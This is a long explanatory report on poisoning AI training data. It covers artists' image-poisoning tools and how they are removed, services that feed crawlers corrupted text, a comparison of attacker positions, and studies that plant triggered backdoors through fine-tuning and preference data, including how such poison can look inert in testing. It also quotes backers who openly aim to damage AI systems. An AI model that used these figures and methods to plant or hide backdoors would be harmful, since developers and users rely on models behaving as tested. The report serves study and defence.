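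With only 50 altered pictures of a concept in the training data, 70% to 80% of attempts to draw it failed, rising to more than 84% with 200. The crude mislabelling attack needed 500 to 1,000 pictures to do comparable damage. Some pictures that passed the test were also useless, such as a dog with six legs. With 50 altered pictures, people judged only 20% of the pictures that passed to be usable.

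Poisoning one concept also affects similar ones, so a user can't avoid the damage by asking for a puppy instead. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing for concepts at different distances from the poisoned one in the model's representation of words. Words within about 4.8 of each other are close in meaning.

| Distance from poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 altered pictures | 200 | 300 |
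|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's. But distance doesn't capture every connection. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, even though the prompt didn't mention fantasy. It didn't affect pictures in Van Gogh's style.

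Poisoning many concepts at once can damage the whole model. After Shan's team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL drew even unrelated subjects badly and scored worse than a generator from 2017. The team used 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data in the update was poisoned. Artists would find it much harder to supply a fifth of a developer's data than a hundred pictures of one subject.

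### Why rare concepts are easier to poison

A training set may contain hundreds of millions of pictures but relatively few of any one thing. Shan and colleagues found that in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures, 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures. To poison one concept, an attacker has to outweigh only the clean pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

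When the team added more clean pictures of a concept, the number of altered ones needed for a 90% success rate rose proportionally, averaging about 2% of the related clean pictures. This attack's success therefore depends more on the share of pictures of one subject that are altered than on the number. Unlike the trigger in Souly's experiments, the word "dog" also appears with many clean pictures, and each of them counteracts Nightshade.

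The 2% figure comes from the small generator that the team trained from scratch. If it also held for training from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, the numbers would be much larger than 100.

| Concept | Related clean pictures | Altered pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Fantasy | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

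The three existing generators needed far fewer altered pictures, although they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. This is probably because the poison arrived in a small, late update. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions mention dogs, so an update of 100,000 similar pictures would contain about 100 of them. Adding 100 altered pictures would make half of the update's dog pictures poisoned. After an update with 500 altered pictures, training on a further 200,000 clean pictures reduced the attack's success rate only to 84%.

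A group of artists might alter a few thousand pictures of dragons, but they would probably have to agree on a target, because Nightshade gets much of its strength from moving every picture of a concept towards the same one. If one artist moved dragons towards bananas and another moved them towards chairs, their changes might partly cancel out. Shan's team suggests that companies could coordinate, with Disney altering its pictures of Cinderella and agreeing with other owners on how to treat pictures of mermaids.

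### How well Glaze hides a style

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze mainly by asking artists to compare original works with a forger's imitations. When the forger had trained on unaltered art, the artists rated the protection successful in about 4% to 5% of cases. With Glaze, they rated it successful in 93% to 94% of cases, and in 87% when only a quarter of the forger's training pictures were altered. More than 92% of the artists surveyed were willing to post pictures altered this much.

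The Glaze team also sent altered art to Scenario, a commercial service that fine-tuned image generators on customers' pictures. Artists judged the protection successful in about 92% of cases, compared with 6% to 7% for unaltered art. This is evidence that Glaze worked in 2023 against a real service whose model and methods the team didn't know.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on art by ten artists, protected with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Paid workers then compared the resulting imitations with imitations of unprotected art. They would choose the imitations of protected art half the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

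For Glaze the figure was 30%, even though the researchers had only switched to another standard fine-tuning program and had not yet tried to remove the alterations. They calculated that Glaze's own tests implied at most 10%. The two teams also asked different people different questions. Artists may notice faults that paid workers miss, and Hönig's team found that most artists it approached didn't want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. But most of an artist's customers aren't artists, so the artist could still lose work to an imitation that satisfies ordinary viewers.

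### Removing the alterations

In 2023, IMPRESS became the first method built to remove these alterations. Glaze's makers replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that it had little effect for artists who weren't famous historical figures.

Hönig and colleagues then tried three simple ways to clean the pictures before training, plus an extended version of IMPRESS. The best of the four methods was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it with a program that sharpens noisy images. Workers preferred the resulting imitations in more than 40% of comparisons for the typical artist, whichever tool had protected the art. The figures were 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for living ones, so IMPRESS's supposed limitation didn't apply here. A forger could try all four methods and keep the best picture, which did at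 least as well as training on unprotected art.

The makers updated Glaze to version 2.1 to resist this attack. In a note on the Glaze website, they acknowledge that Hönig's code produced better pictures than their own attempt to copy the method. They also say that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that results vary a good deal between artists and styles. Hönig's study did not cover Nightshade.

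*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detects and removes the alterations that artists make to their images with the Chicago programs. Anyone can run these programs, so the researchers could make as many altered pictures as they liked and train a model to recognise the alterations. Given a new picture, LightShed reconstructs the change that one of the programs would have made. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it flags the picture if the reconstruction contains enough information, then subtracts the reconstruction from the picture.

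LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The general-purpose filters in the original Nightshade paper had caught less than half of the altered pictures. A developer who knows which tool to look for can therefore detect far more altered pictures than one searching for anything unusual. Foerster's team reports that LightShed also effectively removed the changes made by Nightshade and Glaze.

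If a developer detects altered pictures and discards them all, the artist has still kept the work out of the training data. Nightshade's makers suggested that the tool might end up as this kind of "do-not-train" filter. But a developer who can also remove the alterations has no need to discard the pictures. LightShed's code is available only for research, though a company could build something similar.

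Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed that a forger may not need special software. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and told them to remove noise. This worked in all eight case studies, which covered six kinds of protection. In a test with human judges on art protected by Mist, the method beat LightShed. More capable models generally cleaned pictures better, so the tools that can remove artists' protection are improving even without anyone trying to attack it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) similarly found that cleaning pictures protected by Mist or another tool, PhotoGuard, let a forger fine-tune on them again.

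### Why stronger alterations may not help

A tool could make larger or less predictable changes, but these would spoil more of the picture. Foerster and her colleague Phillip Rieger discussed this problem with Fast Company Middle East for *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* According to the article, changes random enough to block LightShed might make a picture unrecognisable. Nightshade's changes already show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they may spoil a cartoon more than an oil painting.

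Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design alterations that would withstand their own removal method. They added the image-editing model to the search for alterations in two protection schemes, but the same model could still remove the alterations. They suggest hiding changes in broad patterns across the picture instead of in fine detail, an approach they consider promising after analysing VINE, a watermarking scheme that uses it. But cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed VINE's watermark.

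Artists also can't easily tell whether a tool has protected a particular picture. Hönig's team found that protection varied greatly between artists and that existing tools offered no way to check it. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) presents a way to predict how well an individual work is protected. Its experiments cover 300 artworks, six protection methods other than Glaze and nine strengths of alteration. However, the main experiments assume that the forger doesn't try to clean the pictures before training on them, so a good score would be most useful against a forger who skips this step.

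### Posting once, while the attacks improve

An artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture, but a forger can download the picture and wait for a better way to remove the protection. Replacing the picture on the artist's website later doesn't change copies that forgers or web archives already hold. Glaze came out in March 2023, and three methods of removing its protection followed: IMPRESS later that year, noisy upscaling in June 2024, and LightShed in 2025. Even if the current version of Glaze resisted all three, pictures altered with the first version would remain as vulnerable as before. Shan's team acknowledged in 2023 that Glaze was unlikely to be future-proof and described it as a way to help artists while laws and regulations caught up.

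Temporary protection can still be worth having. In the team's survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about the theft of their older styles. But Hönig and colleagues argue that false confidence could leave artists worse off, because they may post work they would otherwise keep offline. If an artist already has many unaltered pictures online, a forger can also train on those and ignore the altered ones.

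Nightshade needs to work only until a developer has trained on the pictures, because a removal method invented afterwards doesn't repair the finished model. But the developer can return to an older model, or clean the stored pictures and train again. The program is also public, so a developer can study it and test a dataset for altered pictures before spending money on training.

### Downloads and deployed models

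People had downloaded Glaze 740,000 times by June 2023, and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By mid-2025, their combined downloads had passed 8.8 million, according to the LightShed project's website. Glaze's home page now offers version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards.

These figures show that many artists want protection, but they don't measure how many altered pictures the artists posted, how many of those a developer collected, or how many survived resizing and filtering. Some people may have downloaded the programs several times or never used them.

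Nightshade's published experiments also used models that the researchers had trained or updated themselves. To show an effect on a commercial generator, an investigator would need to find one that had become worse at drawing a particular concept and trace the change to altered pictures in its training data, which outsiders can rarely access. A developer could trace the change, but might return to the previous model without reporting the problem.

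## Website owners who feed crawlers corrupted text

Artists can hide changes in a picture's pixels, but writers can hardly corrupt an article for models without readers noticing. Some website owners therefore send crawlers different text from what they show people. Poison Fountain, a service launched in January 2026, supplies these owners with an endless stream of subtly broken code and prose.

### Poison Fountain's aims and backers

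The project is meant mainly to harm AI systems, not to protect websites. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the organisers' statement on their site that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. One member told the technology site The Register that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

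The same person said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and no company or named employee appears to have confirmed it. Where the members work matters little to how the service operates, because the poison enters from outside the companies, through ordinary websites.

If the otter enthusiast joined, they would set their web server to recognise crawlers and forward those requests to Poison Fountain. The service writes a new page for each request, and the crawler receives it as if it were part of the plumbing site. Human visitors still see the usual plumbing advice. Owners can also hide links to the poison in their pages. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds such links for visitors who aren't logged in.

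For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. About half were code, and most of the rest resembled technical documentation. Three researchers checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error in 68% of them. More than half of the code samples misused a real software library, and 42% of the prose samples stated an invented fact. One sports report, for instance, named a baseball team that doesn't exist.

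### Adoption and effect

There is little evidence that many people use Poison Fountain. In 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, Zhang and colleagues found 64 mentions of it, compared with 465 of Nightshade. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit community. (Reddit posts are only a rough guide, since an owner can install the service without telling anyone.)

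The team also searched Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, or one in 900 million pages at about 2.1 billion pages per crawl. All 14 came from the developer's own address. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent installation the team could check. The true number could be higher, because the team could check only addresses people had disclosed, and a site that forwards crawlers to the poison serves it under the site's own address.

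Nobody has published an experiment that trains a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown. The 250-document result is a poor guide because Poison Fountain's errors vary and share no trigger, and general damage depends more on the poisoned share of the data than on the number of poisoned documents. To make up 0.1% of one crawl, Poison Fountain would need about 2.1 million pages in it. Errors about an obscure software library might do more harm per page, since few accurate pages would contradict them, but the service would have to repeat the same error many times.

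Some reports of successful poisoning may concern live search rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and says that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, is designed more to trap crawlers than to corrupt models. Its developer, Aaron B, began planning it after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. It generates an endless maze of linked pages and sends them slowly. The text comes from a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The result uses ordinary words but soon stops making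 sense.

According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze to Trap AI Crawlers In*, Aaron B says website owners can use Nepenthes defensively, to hide their real pages among false ones, or offensively, to waste a crawler's computing power and fill its storage with nonsense.

Iocaine, a similar tool, produces titles, strings of words and links. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of it and on an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On the Iocaine site, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler with a limit on pages per site, such as Common Crawl's, would leave when it reached that limit.

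Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, released a milder trap in March 2025. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that the company generates decoy pages in advance with an open AI model and adds hidden links to them when it detects unauthorised crawling. Site owners have to opt in. The decoys concern real scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site, because Cloudflare doesn't want to spread misinformation. (A model writes them, so some errors may still get through.)

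AI Labyrinth also helps Cloudflare identify crawlers. The company reasons that no person would follow four links into irrelevant text, so it adds visitors who do to its list of suspected bots. Blocking a crawler immediately would prompt its operator to disguise it another way. Decoys that did end up in training data would mainly waste space, whereas Poison Fountain's pages are meant to teach the model errors.

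### What a developer's filters would catch

Zhang and colleagues passed the text through their own reconstructions of the public filtering pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older corpus from Google. The table shows how much of the text survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
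| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The filters removed much of Poison Fountain's prose because of its form rather than its errors. They removed about the same share of genuine documentation, or more. The unfiltered pages passed the filters less often than the poison did, partly because all three pipelines require English and only 28% of those pages were in English.

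For code, the team used the filters behind StarCoder2, an open programming model. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2 was trained on files in public repositories, not on web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the poisoned code to a repository. Another tool, Slopinator, automates that step.

Removing duplicates doesn't help much, since 98% of the collected responses were unique. Checking whether the code refers to functions that exist doesn't help much either. Among Python samples that used the standard library, 3.4% referred to something missing from it, about the same as in real code (3.8%).

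A developer could instead have a language model read each page for mistakes. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. A model that could run the code might do better but would cost much more per page.

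Checking the source may take fewer resources. The team suggests using public disclosures, such as Reddit posts by owners who say they have installed a tool. A developer could also fetch some pages again with an ordinary browser and compare the two versions. This could expose a site that treats crawlers differently, but it would mean disguising the crawler, which site owners object to.

Leading AI companies have all developed countermeasures to poisoning, according to a 2024 report by Microsoft's Laxmi Korada that Ars Technica cites. Outsiders can't test how well these work against Poison Fountain. Later training on programming tasks with automatic tests should also favour working code, though nobody has measured whether it would undo the damage from this kind of poisoning.

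### Self-defence

Supporters of these tools argue that website owners pay for their servers and owe nothing to crawlers they have asked to stay away. Research cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some scrapers ignore robots.txt and others obey only parts of it. Shan and colleagues, who made Nightshade, argue similarly for artists, pointing out that AI companies have far more power than the people whose work they collect and can disregard opt-out lists.

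This argument fits a tool that poisons only crawlers that ignore a request to stay away. The Discourse plugin works this way by default, since it adds a robots.txt rule against collecting the poisoned pages. Poison Fountain's own feed has no such rule and returns generated text at every address, including the one where a crawler would look for robots.txt. The Nepenthes developer's site also leaves its maze open to crawlers. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so it probably collected these pages because no rule prohibited it.

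Opponents also defend crawling itself. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites, but points out that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive rely on the same kind of automated access. If a trap meant for an AI company's crawler caught an archive's instead, false pages could end up in the historical record.

For images, the self-defence argument supports Glaze more clearly than Nightshade, because Glaze mainly affects forgers while Nightshade can affect anyone who uses the finished model. Artists who use either tool alter only their own pictures, but a site that uses Poison Fountain passes on text that someone else generated to do damage.

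### Civil disobedience or sabotage

In Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), three researchers at Monash University argue that poisoning may be justified even where it is illegal. They write that it may be ethical civil disobedience if governments allow AI companies to harm people's privacy, work or safety. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help keep a constitutional system stable, and compare poisoning to historical sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

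Rawls had in mind open protest by people who accept the legal consequences and want to change a law or policy. Poison Fountain announces its purpose publicly, but its backers are anonymous and doubt that regulation can work. In the hotel example, the harm also fell on the guests, who got salt in their coffee. The Monash researchers acknowledge this problem, writing that because people trust AI systems too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

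Poison Fountain's backers argue that if machine intelligence endangers everyone, a less capable model is better for its users too, whether or not those users agree. This argument doesn't depend on ignored requests or stolen work, and the backers would hardly object to the word "sabotage". Accepting the argument requires believing that the danger is real and that bad data would reduce it. Bad data might fail to do so, because a company could improve its filters and carry on as before, or release a model that is just as powerful but makes more mistakes.

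*Data Leverage* (2020), which studies how the public can pressure technology companies, notes that poisoning generally involves deception and affects a platform's other users. But if a company detects the poisoned data and deletes it, the result is closer to a strike, in which people withhold their data. That would suit a site owner who, like many artists, mainly wants to keep work out of training, but it would defeat Poison Fountain's purpose. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to either the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text online.

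Small and open developers may suffer more than the companies the protesters are targeting, because they often rely on public crawls and can't afford expensive checks. Zhang and colleagues found one page of garbled Nepenthes text among 443 million documents in two of the crawls behind FineWeb. One page in that many is harmless, and researchers can't search the private corpora for comparison, but open projects are the only kind of developer known to have taken in any of this text. Protesters who fear all advanced AI might accept harm to small and open developers, but those protesting against a few large companies probably would not.

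### The law in the United States and Europe

Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) describes several possible claims that US website owners have against crawlers, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Showing that a crawler ignored a robots.txt file helps them less. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI that ignoring the file does not violate the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes this as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. The ruling did not address whether an owner may respond with corrupted text.

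The CFAA could also apply to the poisoner. The relevant part, quoted in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, think a poisoning attack could plausibly break this law. But they ask when an innocuous input becomes malicious, and when a system with an open-ended purpose counts as damaged.

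Poison Fountain has said publicly that it wants to inflict damage, which would help a prosecutor prove intent. Cloudflare could point out that its decoy pages are factual, and an artist using Glaze could say they were trying to protect their style. Any of them could argue that the crawler requested the file and the developer chose to train on it. An AI company's terms of service might forbid poisoning, but they would not normally bind a site owner who never agreed to them.

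According to the Monash researchers, the EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures against poisoning, but the legal position of individuals who poison data is less clear. They add that poisoning could bring criminal penalties under UK computer misuse law. An ignored request may carry more legal weight in the EU than in the US, because the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets owners use machine-readable means to reserve their work from most commercial text and data mining. Such a reservation could strengthen an owner's copyright claim, but the directive doesn't expressly permit poisoning.

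No court in the United States or Europe appears to have ruled on whether owners may deliberately give crawlers corrupted text or altered images. A developer that sued would probably have to disclose which sites it had crawled and show how the corrupted data had harmed its model.

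## The positions compared

The table below compares twelve attacker positions on the five questions from the first section. In the last column, "incident" means people have carried out an attack from that position, "experiment" means researchers have tested one under roughly the limits a real attacker would face, and "assumed" means nobody has shown one.

| Position | Can write | How much | Survives to training | Known effect | Cost if caught | Evidence |
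|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Whole pages | Thousands | About 1 in 20 pages fetched | Gibberish from 250 documents; a reliable malicious command took about 500,000 | A domain name | Entry assumed; effect from experiment |
| Commenter | A few lines on others' pages | Thousands | About 4% of comments posted | Bias between two companies, mostly gone after fine-tuning | A deleted comment | Experiment |
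| Buyer of expired domains | Pictures, not captions | 0.01% of a dataset for under $60 a year | Nearly all, if nobody checks hashes | Wrong labels for chosen pictures | The domains | Experiment |
| Wikipedia editor | Article text | Few edits before a ban | Up to 6.5% of attempts reach the dump | Untested | An account | Entry estimated from past edits; effect assumed |
| State-linked network | Articles in dozens of languages | Millions a year | Unknown, though Common Crawl holds many | Citations through live search | Sanctions | Publishing is an incident; training effect assumed |
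| Paid rater | Ratings, sometimes prompts | Hundreds or a few thousand | Most, if checks are loose | Harmful answers at about 5% of comparisons | A job | Access assumed; effect from experiment |
| Data vendor, or a hacker inside one | Examples, ratings, graded tasks | A whole dataset | Nearly all | Harmful answers from 200 tasks | Customers, perhaps prosecution | Break-in is an incident; altered data assumed |
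| Uploader of a public dataset | Whole datasets | Unlimited | Nothing, unless a developer picks it | Wrong software package from 200 examples | An account | Use by a developer assumed; effect from experiment |
| User | Prompts and ratings | Depends on the number of accounts | Unknown | Changed choice between two statements; insecure code | An account | Experiment on a small model; incidents only with spam filters |
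| Insider | Almost anything | Almost unlimited | All of it | Stalled training jobs | A job, a lawsuit or prosecution | Sabotage is an incident; poisoned data assumed |
| Artist | Their own pictures | Hundreds | Unknown | Wrong pictures of chosen subjects | Very little | Use is real; effect from experiment |
| Owner who feeds crawlers false text | Generated pages | Endless | 14 documents found in six crawls | Untested | Unclear legal risk | Use is real; effect assumed |

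Most rows have good evidence for only one half of an attack, either the attacker's entry or the effect on the model. The Pravda network publishes in bulk, but nobody has shown that its articles changed a model through training. For raters, the evidence is good for the effect but not for entry. Researchers have studied both halves for commenters and domain buyers, but in separate experiments.

The evidence on vendors has grown slightly since the first reports about the Mercor breach. On 25 June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told the company's contractors that its investigation was complete and that the breach had affected their personal information. A breach notice is meant to warn people about their own data, so it is weak evidence on whether the hackers could also edit training data.

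### Reach and control

Almost anyone can publish a page or post a comment cheaply and anonymously. But these outsiders usually don't know which pages a developer will keep, and their text goes in before all the later stages of training. People closer to the finished model need fewer poisoned items or can place them better. But there are fewer such people, and the developer usually has their name on a contract or login record.

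The positions differ widely even in what share of an attacker's material gets into training. To get 200 items in, a publisher with average luck needs a crawler to fetch about 4,000 pages, a commenter has to post about 5,000 comments, and a vendor has to write 200 examples.

Buyers of expired domains are an exception, because the makers of some datasets publish the addresses they use. Carlini and colleagues looked for ways to plant data "without guessing beforehand which parts of the web will be collected", and a list of addresses makes guessing unnecessary. Wikipedia's editors similarly know when the next dump will start.

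Users are a more serious test because they are nearly anonymous, yet their ratings enter training late. They don't control the wording of the answers they rate, but the coin-flip prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* got around this. GPT-5 responded to them with the false sentence 43% of the time. An attacker can therefore easily get a false answer to approve, even from a strong model, but it is harder to make the trained model repeat it. In a preliminary run with Zephyr, where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the planted content appeared in only 16% of answers to open questions. Insecure code appeared in about 60%, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely.

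Anonymous uploaders of datasets also reach a late stage, but they can't make a developer choose their data.

Hackers are the clearest exception to the trade-off because they can use an employee's access without leaving their own name in the login records. A developer that carefully vets its staff and suppliers therefore screens only some of the people who can act from their positions.

### Why the numbers don't form a ranking

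Sorting the attacks by how little poison they need doesn't work, because the order depends on whether the poison is measured by count or by share of the data. In two of the best-known results, Souly and colleagues made models write gibberish with 250 documents, and Rando and Tramèr corrupted reward models with 212 comparisons. The rater's attack looks slightly easier by count, but the publisher's looks about 3,000 times easier by share, because the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and the 212 comparisons were 0.5% of the preference data.

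| | Publisher | Rater, reward model | Rater, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 250 documents | 212 comparisons | About 2,130 comparisons |
| Share of the data | 0.00016% of tokens | 0.5% of comparisons | 5% of comparisons |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Higher scores for harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful answers after a trigger |
| Tested on | Base model | Reward model | Assistant after reinforcement learning |

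The two studies had different goals and measured success at different stages, though both tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. A fairer comparison would use finished assistants. The rater's figure is then about 2,130, but the publisher has no matching figure because Souly's team did not test whether the gibberish survived post-training. The closest substitute is from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where 2,500 documents left a weak backdoor in a finished agent and 500,000 left a strong one, but that study planted a different behaviour from either of the others.

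The ranking could also change with the size of the dataset. If a rater needs 5% of the comparisons, that is 250 in a set of 5,000, the same number a publisher needs, but 50,000 in a set of a million. The publisher would still need about 250 documents if Souly's result holds. These counts also don't measure effort. A script can write 250 documents in minutes, but a crawler might have to fetch 5,000 such pages before 250 entered the corpus. A rater has to work through every comparison by hand.

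Even the direction of the effect of model size differs between studies. Larger models kept more of the poison in the agentic experiments but less of it in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. A developer can use these figures to judge whether a particular attack is plausible, but not to decide which position to worry about most.

### Poison at two stages

Each row of the comparison describes an attacker who acts from one position. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested poisoning at two stages of training together. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which a harmful request was refused. They added a trigger sentence to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. For the second stage, they took the preference data that Rando and Tramèr had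 used, added the trigger to some prompts, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained the models on the result.

When 2% of the refusals (90 examples) were poisoned, the model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of triggered requests right after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then cut this rate almost to zero, whether the developer used DPO or a reward model. Someone who tested the finished model would think the poisoned examples had done nothing. The researchers call this the single-attacker illusion. Each attack looks negligible alone, so testing each stage separately underestimates what the attacks can do together.

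The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO. The total counts assume the team used all of the dataset's roughly 42,500 comparisons.

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Poisoned items in total (approx.) | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

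The researchers treat poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons as the same budget as poisoning 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the comparisons. But there are far more comparisons than refusals, so the split attack poisoned about 30% fewer items and was more efficient than the percentages suggest. The attack in the last row, which they describe as having a greater total budget, poisoned the fewest items of the three attacks that poisoned 1.5% or less of the comparisons. Most of the effect seems to come from the poisoned comparisons, which seem to work better when a few refusals are poisoned too.

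With a reward model, the attack needed both kinds of poison. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons produced almost no harmful answers by itself, but adding poisoned refusals made the attack largely succeed on the bigger models. The attack did not succeed on the smallest model even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned.

This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, whose attack succeeded at 5%. They also used the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came first, so their experiment did not test an attack on ratings alone. They write that the attack works without poisoning the fine-tuning data, so differences in how the two teams trained their models may also explain the conflict.

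In all these joint results, one attacker used the same trigger at both stages. The researchers also tested a different trigger at each stage, as two attackers who didn't know each other would probably use. They poisoned 1% of the data at each stage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO, then scored its answers with a clean reward model, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same result as the preference trigger alone, so the two attackers gained little from each other's work.

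The combination is more worrying when one person or company holds both positions. A vendor might sell a developer both example answers and ratings, or an insider might have access to both datasets. A rater could also agree on a phrase with someone who writes examples.

The order of the stages also matters. When the researchers put a clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and the reward-model stage, it suppressed the fine-tuning poison, and poisoned comparisons could no longer revive it. Clean DPO did not remove the malicious command in the agentic study. A plausible reason is that the DPO data in that study had nothing to do with downloading scripts, while here it taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour the poison was meant to prevent. Later training may remove only the kinds of poisoned behaviour that it covers.

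### What the official guidance covers

In May 2025 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but much of the advice also applies to companies that train the largest models.

The agencies put most weight on integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the data without permission. They recommend hashes, an append-only record of changes, and a digital signature from each person who revises any dataset, including preference data. They say the developer should stop a training run and audit the data if the record fails its check at the start of the run. They also want developers to hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data.

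These checks can expose a domain buyer who swaps a picture or a hacker who edits a vendor's files. But a dishonest rater could put a valid signature on every false rating, and those ratings would pass the checks.

Crawled web pages have no trusted earlier version to compare them with, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer might use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would probably stop the otter enthusiast, who has one website. It would work badly against the Pravda network, which republishes the same stories on many sites, and it would discard true information that only one site reports. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it, but a developer that needs trillions of tokens can hardly follow that advice. They call filtering malicious data at this scale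 "a best-effort endeavor".

Their advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones looks weaker now than it did in May 2025. They say it works when the poisoned examples are few, but Souly's team found a few months later that 250 poisoned documents still worked with 20 times as much clean text. Extra clean data helps more against poison without a secret trigger, such as Nightshade's altered dog images, as long as it includes plenty of ordinary dog images.

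The agencies also suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a gradual change points to natural drift. But a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses the trigger.

### Which defence reaches which position

The table combines the agencies' advice with the defences that researchers have proposed for particular positions.

| Position | Most direct defence | What can still get through |
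|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Preferring trusted sources; agreement between sites | Plausible pages on subjects that few others cover |
| Commenter | Removing comments or filtering them separately | Posts on forums, where comments are the main text |
| Buyer of expired domains | Hashes | Swapped pictures, if the downloader skips the check |
| Wikipedia editor | Random or delayed copying | Errors that human editors don't notice |
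| State-linked network | Blocklists of known sites | Copies and translations on other sites |
| Paid rater | Several raters per item; separate people to write prompts | Raters who collude |
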